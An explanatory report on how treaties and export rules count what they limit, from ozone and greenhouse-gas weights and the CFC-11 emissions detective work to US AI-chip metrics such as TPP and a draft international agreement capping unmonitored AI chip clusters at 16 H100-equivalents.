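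Scientists could give only a range for the ozone-depleting potential of some gases. HCFC-235, for example, has a potential between 0.03 and 0.52, depending on how its atoms are arranged. The protocol counts such gases at the top of the range, so uncertainty never lowers a party's total. For warming potential, by contrast, it counts a listed gas with no published value as zero until the parties agree on one.

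### Adjustments and amendments

According to a footnote to the CFC list, the weights are estimates that the parties will revise periodically. The parties can correct a weight or tighten the limits on a listed gas through an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A party that can't accept it has to leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

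Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Almost all countries have ratified the Kigali Amendment of 2016, but Iran has not. An Iranian official blamed US and Israeli attacks for the delay, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

Adjustments can take effect quickly. The parties agreed a set of them in December 1995, and most were to bind every party from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). By contrast, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force. Adjustments also made the limits on CFCs much stricter. The original text only required developed countries to halve their use by the end of the century. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop almost completely by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

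Governments make these decisions, but the protocol requires them to review the controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers industry and the alternatives available to it.

Governments have rarely changed the ozone weights. One exception was methyl bromide, a pesticide, whose weight the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered from 0.7 to 0.6. This made little difference to anyone's obligations, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its group and its limits are percentages of each party's own consumption in 1991. If a party calculates both years with the same weight, the correction cancels out. Other weights have stayed the same even though scientific estimates changed. Later assessments put halon-1211 at more than twice the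 3.0 in the annex, but by then the limits on halons were at or close to zero, so a higher weight would have had little or no effect.

### Carbon-dioxide equivalents

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used global warming potentials to limit industrialised countries' emissions. It put six gases or families of gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, into one basket, so a country could make up for extra carbon dioxide by cutting methane. The weights came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its estimates for methane have changed with almost every report:

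| IPCC report | Methane's weight over 100 years | Over 20 years | Agreement that uses the report's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 56 | Kyoto, 2008–2012 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | 62 | None |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 72 | Kyoto, 2013–2020; Kigali (not for methane) |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 84 | Paris |
| Sixth (2021) | about 28 | about 81 | None so far |

A country that emits 100 million tons of carbon dioxide and 10 million tons of methane has a total of 310 million tons under the oldest weight for methane and 380 million under the Paris one. The change in weight raises its total by 23% with no change in emissions. Each agreement therefore has to specify which report's weights apply.

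Kyoto did this by period. Its parties used the second report's 100-year values for 2008–2012, and any revision could apply only to periods agreed after that revision, so a change in the values partway through a period could not put a country over its limit.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, so the common unit is mainly used for reporting. The rules adopted in 2018 require countries to use the fifth report's 100-year values until the parties agree on a later report. Countries may add figures in other units.

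The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the amendment limits them in carbon-dioxide equivalents. The protocol's annexes list the weight for each gas as a number that matches the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, and the parties can change these weights through the protocol's adjustment procedure. Developed countries must cut their HFC consumption to 15% of a baseline by 2036, and developing countries must cut theirs to 15% or 20% in the 2040s.

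Here too, a party can greatly reduce its count by switching gases. A common refrigerant for air conditioners is an equal mixture of HFC-32, which counts as 675, and HFC-125, which counts as 3,500. Replacing the mixture with pure HFC-32 cuts the count by 68% for the same tonnage. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

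A treaty that followed each report instead of fixing its weights would also have cut the weight of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, by 16% and then reversed nearly all of the cut. The fourth report gave the gas a weight of 14,800, the fifth lowered it to 12,400, and the sixth raised it to 14,600.

### Short-lived and long-lived gases

Methane lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, while much of the carbon dioxide released stays there for centuries. Methane's weight is therefore three times as high over 20 years as over 100. No physical measurement can determine which period is right, because the answer depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with later. The choice also has financial consequences, since using 100 years instead of 20 favors countries with many cattle over countries that burn a lot of coal.

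Some climate scientists, including Myles Allen at Oxford, object to any fixed weight. If a country emits the same amount of methane every year, the new gas roughly replaces what breaks down, so the methane in the air stops growing and adds little further warming. The same steady flow of carbon dioxide keeps piling up. They proposed GWP*, which treats a rise in the rate of methane emissions like a one-off release of carbon dioxide. One version, from 2019, is:

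Carbon-dioxide equivalent = 28 × (4 × methane this year − 3.75 × methane 20 years ago)

Three invented countries show what it does (all figures in millions of tons):

| Country | Methane 20 years ago | Methane this year | Equivalent at a fixed weight of 28 | Equivalent under GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 280 | 70 |
| Slowly falling | 10 | 9 | 252 | −42 |
| Growing from a low level | 2 | 4 | 112 | 238 |

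GWP* tracks temperature better than the fixed weight, but it would be hard to defend as a counting unit for national limits. The third country emits less than half as much methane as the second, yet the formula counts 238 million tons against it and gives the second a credit. Critics say this rewards countries for having polluted in the past. Supporters answer that GWP* measures warming, and that who should bear the burden is a separate question. That is a fair answer for a scientific measure, but national limits have to settle both how much warming emissions cause and who should bear the burden.

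A stable weight is useful even when it is wrong. Governments and companies that plan years ahead need to know what a ton will count for. With GWP*, a ton of methane would count differently in different countries, which would complicate trading, and the other parties would have to check emissions from 20 years ago as well as today's. A wrong weight does little harm as long as each country is measured against its own past and its mix of gases stays the same, but it does more harm when countries swap one gas for another, because the weight determines whether the swap was worth making. Negotiators could avoid that problem by setting separate limits for short-lived and long-lived gases, much as the Montreal Protocol separates halons from CFCs, although countries would lose some freedom to make the cheapest cuts.

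### Checking the reports against the air

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report every year how much of each gas they produce, import and export. The treaty gives no party a right to inspect another's factories. But most CFCs eventually leak into the air, where scientists can measure the total without anyone's permission.

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was practically zero, apart from uses that don't release it. The gas was still leaking from old foam and equipment, known as the "bank", but those leaks should have shrunk every year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that the concentration at remote stations fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017.

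The air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or some 5.5 million tons. Natural processes, mainly sunlight in the upper atmosphere, destroy about one ton in 57 each year, or 96,000 tons. But the concentration was falling by only one part per trillion a year, or 24,000 tons, so roughly 72,000 tons of new gas must have been entering the air each year. The scientists' own model gave emissions of 67,000 tons a year for 2014–2016, up 13,000 ± 5,000 tons (about 25%) from 54,000 in 2002–2012.

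Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the fall, and Montzka and colleagues accepted that these might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. In Hawaii, autumn air that carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia had also begun to carry extra CFC-11. Faster leaks from the bank were improbable because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

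When the parties met in November 2018, six months after the paper came out, they asked both panels for reports and asked every party to disclose possible breaches, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11.

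Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, then narrowed down the source. CFC-11 levels spiked when polluted air passed over the stations, and the spikes had grown after 2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, or 40–60% of the global increase. The rise came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Nature Asia (2019). China stepped up inspections and closed some illegal plants, but it found far less production than the air measurements implied.

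*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the Scientific Assessment Panel's answer to the parties, found that emissions fell anyway, by 18,000 tons in 2019, back to the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop. Montzka helped write the report, so it was not wholly independent, but it drew on two separate networks of stations. The panel expected the episode to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by only 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide.

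The total excess is much less certain. Chipperfield and colleagues put it at between 120,000 and 440,000 tons up to 2019, because nobody knows exactly how much the old bank should have leaked. Some of the illegal gas is probably also still in new foam, where air measurements can't detect it. The location of the sources behind the rest of the global increase has not been confirmed, because few regions have stations downwind. In 2019 the parties asked the panel to identify the gaps in coverage. They also asked any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*.

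The same check has since found a mismatch for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3* (2024), the parties noted "with concern" that the air still held substantially more HFC-23 than their own reports accounted for. The discrepancy came up again around their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, with calls for better monitoring, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

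## AI chips counted by processing performance: United States export controls

Chips change every year or two, and a new design can invalidate the assumptions behind the unit used to count it. The weighting factor for CFC-11 needs correcting only when the science improves, because a ton does the same damage today as it did in 1987. US export officials have had to deal with changing chips for decades, and since 2006 they have replaced or revised their unit for computing hardware four times.

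The United States imposes its export controls unilaterally. It decides which chips companies may sell abroad, mainly to hold back China, and accepts no limit on its own chips. The controls therefore show how a counting unit works when applied to real chips and to sellers who look for ways around it, but not whether two rivals could agree on one.

### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

In the 1990s the unit was composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It counted operations on numbers of any length but gave short ones less weight:

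Weight of one operation = 1/3 + bit length ÷ 96

US export controls measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), counting a 64-bit operation as 1, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that the thresholds kept going out of date. Between January 2001 and early 2002, the United States raised the threshold above which sales to countries such as China and Russia needed special permission from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

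The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, dropped CTP in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Its main complaint was that CTP rated clusters of cheap, widely available microprocessors as highly as vector computers, which were expensive special-order machines that applied one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Officials thought vector computers mattered more for national security. BIS also objected that CTP counted operations on short numbers.

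The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (64-bit operations per second × 0.9 for a vector processor, or × 0.3 for any other)

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weighting counts a vector computer three times as much as an ordinary one of the same speed. The export control threshold rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops to 29 by 2018. APP still applies to conventional high-performance computers.

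In 2006, officials stopped counting operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which makes their measure unsuitable for AI chips. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need 64-bit numbers, but AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 37 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second and an H100 performs 67 trillion. By this measure, a B200 counts as little more than half an H100, although it is 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits.

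### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first rule for AI chips. It restricted a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, had a processing score of 4,992 and a data transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

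A year later the bureau rewrote the entry for AI chips in its control list, known as 3A090, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first measure became total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count that as two operations, hence the 2, so in practice TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. The technical notes to the entry settle several points that a seller might otherwise exploit:

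- The speed is the highest that the maker claims in a manual or brochure, not what a user achieves.
- If a chip also has a mode that skips zeros, only the speed without that mode counts.
- If the two numbers to be multiplied differ in length, the longer one sets the bit length.
- If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result is the chip's TPP.

The next table works this out from the makers' published speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

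| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | no 4-bit mode | 2,368 |
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | no 4-bit mode | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 | 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 140,000 |

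For the first four chips, the bit length makes no difference, because halving it doubles the chip's speed and the product of the two stays the same. Rubin is different because its gains were mostly at 8 and 4 bits. The rule uses the higher product, so a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s, although it is only 4.0 times as fast at 16 bits.

Even Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is debatable. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for running finished models, using hardware that compresses data during computation. If that speed counted, the TPP would be 200,000. The notes exclude speeds that depend on skipping zeros, but it isn't clear whether they exclude this one.

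Because TPP takes the highest value across bit lengths, a chip with modest 16-bit speed but fast arithmetic on shorter numbers still gets a high TPP. But TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That weighting is wrong for an operator whose model works about as well at 4 bits, because the number of operations the chip completes is then what matters. At their shortest bit lengths, a B200 completes 9,000 trillion operations per second and an H100 completes 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 4.5, while their TPPs differ by a factor of 2.3. Removing the B200's 4-bit mode would not change its TPP.

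The weight given to operations of different bit lengths reflects a judgement about what the hardware is for, and the three American units differ widely. Compared with one 64-bit operation, a 4-bit operation would count as 0.375 under the MTOPS formula, 0.0625 under TPP and zero under APP.

### Chips designed to the thresholds

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached its thresholds for both processing performance and link speed, so a maker could avoid the restriction by keeping a chip below one of them. Nvidia slowed the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and called that version the H800. Both modified chips performed AI arithmetic as fast as the originals.

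Slow links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Engineers can work around some of this delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reorganised the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), and added a threshold for performance density:

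Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips.

The rule also split AI chips into two groups. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the first as the most powerful data-centre chips and the second as less powerful ones that could still train large AI systems. The thresholds are:

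- 3A090.a covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density threshold is meant to stop makers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones that a buyer could connect. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but the rule would still restrict it because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 19. A piece would have to be as small as a tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, to avoid the restriction.

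Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800. It does, but both chips also have a TPP above 4,800, so removing the condition on links was enough to restrict them.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
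| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

Nvidia responded to the controls with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Its density of 2.9 is also below 3.2, the level at which the rule restricts a chip with that TPP. Nvidia lowered the density by keeping the H100's large die and cutting its arithmetic speed. This worked because the formula divides TPP by the whole area of the die, including any circuits the maker has switched off. If Nvidia had shrunk the die in proportion to the speed, the density would have stayed at 19 and the rule would have restricted the chip. Makers can therefore get below the density threshold by using a larger die than the chip's performance requires,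 which is expensive but evidently worthwhile for a market the size of China's.

### The H20 and the limits of one number

An H20 counts as 15% of an H100 when measured by total processing performance (TPP). That is roughly fair for training a large model, since arithmetic takes up most of the time. But the new rule dropped the limit on link speed between chips, and the controls had never limited memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and faster memory.

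The first section's example is a chat model with 70 billion parameters. When the model serves a single user, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 48 tokens a second and an H20 to 57, so an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s for this job.

With more users, arithmetic speed begins to matter. Each piece of text takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. At peak 8-bit speed, an H20 can produce at most about 2,100 pieces a second across all its users, and an H100 about 14,100. The H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous users per chip. This simple estimate leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up. Including it would favour the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, over the H100, which has 80.

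An H20 is equivalent to between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the job. TPP can't capture this variation at any bit length because its formula doesn't include memory.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government agreed to allow sales that summer. The published thresholds had permitted the H20 throughout.

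### A national quota in TPP

The United States first used total processing performance (TPP) to decide which individual chips needed an export licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration used it to measure whole shipments. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. According to the instructions on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip in an order and file a separate application for each country with an allocation.

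This is what a counting unit is for. The allocation would have covered any of these numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number of chips in 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 158,253 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 49,898 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,944 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 5,642 |

A limit of 50,000 chips would have let a country buy almost nine times as much total processing performance (TPP) with Rubins as with H100s. The TPP quota kept that total fixed whichever chip the country chose, but it would still have influenced the choice. A country that used its quota on Rubins would have had less than half the 16-bit speed it could have had with H100s, because Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speed counts toward the quota even if the buyer trains models at 16 bits.

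The quota also had gaps. It counted only chips above the 3A090.a thresholds, so H20s used up none of it. A country could have bought 333,600 H20s, which have the same total TPP as its whole allocation of H100s, and still had its full 790 million TPP left. A buyer could also take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without drawing on its country's allocation.

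The quota was never tested in practice. Governments and chip companies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repealed the rule in November 2026, notes that it "has never been enforced".

### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

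The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but a faster memory, at 4.8 terabytes per second. Under the 2023 thresholds, an application to sell it to China faced a presumption of denial. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for exports from the United States, from 15 January, if the chip was below two ceilings:

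| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The second ceiling fills the gap that the H20 exposed. The rule defines memory bandwidth broadly, to include memory chips outside the processor's own package. Any traffic between the processor and memory that the maker does not report as link bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a seller can't leave it out of both. But the ceilings still apply separately, like the ozone treaty's limits on separate groups of gases, and don't set how much memory speed is worth compared with arithmetic.

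Both ceilings are just above the MI325X, whose TPP is 99.6% of the maximum. The rule therefore looks like a list of approved chips written as a formula, and it encourages companies to design chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. This time, though, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. It also limits China's purchases of each product to half of what American customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

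The introduction to the rule states this limit as a share of units shipped, while the binding text states it as a share of aggregate TPP. For any one model of chip, the two shares are equal because every unit has the same TPP. They would differ only if a company could pool several models in one application, which the text doesn't clearly allow or forbid.

The rule is unusual among American controls because it requires physical testing of the unit. Before export, an independent laboratory has to confirm that each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than stated in the application. It can test a representative sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale, and the bureau can revoke its qualification at any time for any reason. This shows that someone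 other than the maker can check a chip's TPP. But the laboratory answers only to the exporting government, and two rivals would need one that both trusted. It also tests the chips before they leave, so its certificate doesn't show where they end up.

### How many chips the limit allowed

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) tried to work out the 50% limit in chips. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington that favours strict controls. Its estimates run from 850,000 to 2.3 million, depending on which chips count:

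| Chips that the government approves | Equivalent number of H200s China could buy |
|---|---|
| H200 only | 850,000 |
| H200 and MI325X | 890,000 |
| Every chip that the rule newly made eligible | 2.3 million |

The first figure comes from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, and halved that number. AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to only 97,000 H200s, so including them makes little difference.

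Most of the gap between the second and third figures comes from older chips, mainly the H100. Nvidia had sold a combined 4.3 million H100s and H200s, of which about 2.3 million were H100s. Assuming the same share of these was sold in the United States, half of those American sales would be about 980,000 chips. The remaining 430,000 or so in the gap would be other eligible chips, such as AMD's. CNAS preferred the lower total because a separate presidential proclamation, which imposes a 25% tariff on each sale, covers only the H200 and the MI325X. The estimates use the same arithmetic but different assumptions about which chips the government would approve.

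The higher total also depends on the unit. An H100 matches an H200 in arithmetic speed but has only 0.7 times its memory bandwidth, so those 980,000 H100s would count as about 680,000 H200s if counted by bandwidth.

All of the inputs are uncertain. Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales by country, so CNAS inferred the 85% share from a survey of where the world's large AI clusters are. If the true share were 75%, the H200 figure would fall to 750,000. The government can make a better estimate, since the rule requires each exporter to report its American shipments.

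CNAS also used TPP to compare the quota with China's own production, which it estimated at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for 2026. This estimate averaged two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei 910Cs and one of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. Based on early reports, CNAS assumed that the 910D would have about the same TPP as an H100. TPP is hard to verify for a chip that nobody outside its home country can buy and test, because outsiders have only the maker's claimed figure.

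Actual exports may also be lower than the limit allows. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let H200s in, while other officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. It called the American rule a statement of current policy that the administration could change at any time. The bureau had not had to consult the public or any other government before issuing it. The rule is therefore easy to revise, but no foreign government could rely on a number that the bureau can change overnight.

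### The rules since November 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies were getting much of their computing from chips they did not own. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of the year.

The November rule, in force since the 19th, counts these rented chips by TPP. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. That threshold is less than half the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export without a licence as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced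 AI Chips* (2026).

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch. It is also equivalent to 333 B200s or 85 Rubins, so one standard rack of 72 Rubins stays under the threshold and two racks exceed it. If the rule used Rubin's 16-bit speed, 187 Rubins would fit under the threshold.

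An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading its machines over several buildings, because the rule adds up sites that share work over a network. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites operating as a single pooled resource. The 1990 test-ban protocol treated explosions close together in much the same way. But sites that aren't linked seem to count separately. A Chinese company that only wanted to run copies of a finished chatbot could therefore rent 11 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators, though it would need linked machines to train one large model.

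Like a cap on a stock of chips, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 11 million TPP all year stays below the threshold but can do far more computing than one that exceeds it by renting 13 million TPP for a week.

Exporters have to find out from data centres who their customers are and who owns or controls those customers, but nobody measures the computing that the customers actually receive. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a violation. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal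 authority for the rule, since the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and a bill to give it that power has not passed.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those sent to American-owned companies whose suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence for China. Neither the bureau's summary of the November rule nor Holland & Knight's list of its main changes mentions the January policy on H200-class chips.

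## H100-equivalents in draft agreements on AI

The United States uses TPP to limit what other countries can buy or rent. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft agreement that would apply TPP to both the United States and China. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, for as long as that danger lasts. It would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under international monitoring. The researchers accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and they call many of their numbers best guesses.

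The draft's counting unit determines which groups of chips a party must declare and open to monitoring. The draft does not cap how many chips a party may own, but a governing council could limit yearly chip production. The draft leaves open whether that limit would be set by number of chips or by their capacity.

### Sixteen H100s

One H100-equivalent is a computing capacity of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. A set of chips that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP) is a "covered chip cluster", which the party would have to house at a declared site. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would submit a register listing the type, number and location of the chips in these clusters, then update it at least every 90 days. The draft cites the ship lists in the 1922 naval treaty as a precedent.

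The draft agreement uses operations per second because its drafters consider it the most relevant measure of a chip, and the H100 because it is a familiar yardstick. Adding up capacity also means the draft does not need an exact definition of an AI chip. It defines the term loosely and leaves the details to an annex, but any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI models count toward the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

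A limit per cluster needs a rule for which chips belong together. Under the draft, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster. The draft doesn't say how close "the same place" is, whereas the 1990 test-ban protocol fixed a circle two kilometres across.

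Twenty-five gigabits per second is faster than almost any home internet connection but much slower than the links in an AI data centre. When chips train a 70-billion-parameter model together, one full set of the updates they exchange is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it takes about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, compared with a sixth of a second over an H100's own links.

### Why 16

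The number 16 depends on the draft's limits on training. Developers could train models freely with up to 10²² FLOP and under monitoring with up to 10²⁴. For models that already exist, further training could use no more than 10²³. The drafters worked out how long an undeclared cluster would need to reach the first and last of these limits, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s each then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second:

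| Total FLOP | What the draft does above this total | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitors the training run | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | Bans further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Bans the training run | 2.0 years |

The drafters' figures are therefore right. In 7.3 days, a small undeclared cluster could carry out a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would take it two years.

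Cost was another reason. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. The drafters would have had reason to set it lower, since an earlier web version notes that 16 is twice the number a related book had described as clearly safe. But they expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be hard to find, and they picked 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They mention 8 as a possible later revision.

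### Two ways to count an operation

The draft counts hardware and training differently. For hardware it uses TPP, so an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. For training it counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as a whole one. This prevents a developer from halving its total by switching to shorter numbers. But it also means that a cluster at the hardware limit reaches the training limit sooner if it uses shorter numbers:

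| Precision | Speed that 253,440 TPP allows (trillion FLOP/s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 15,840 | 4 years |
| 8 bits | 31,680 | 2 years |
| 4 bits | 63,360 | 1 year |

Seven B200s, which can work at 4 bits, have a TPP of 252,000, just under the limit. If training works as well at 4 bits as at 8, the seven chips could finish a banned training run in about a year. That is still slow, but it is half the delay the drafters relied on when they set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents.

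One fix would be to limit total operations per second, counting each chip at its fastest precision. If the drafters set that limit at the 8-bit speed of 16 H100s, an undeclared site could hold at most three B200s instead of seven. A single Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, would exceed the limit.

The unit is also ambiguous for Rubin. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,840, and these two measures agree for the H100. A Rubin counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 8.8 by the second, if its TPP is calculated as in the American rule. The draft adds up TPP to measure a cluster, but it doesn't repeat the American instruction to use the highest result when different bit lengths give different results. An undeclared site could therefore hold three Rubins by the first measure but only one by the second. A conversion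 table in an annex would remove the ambiguity.

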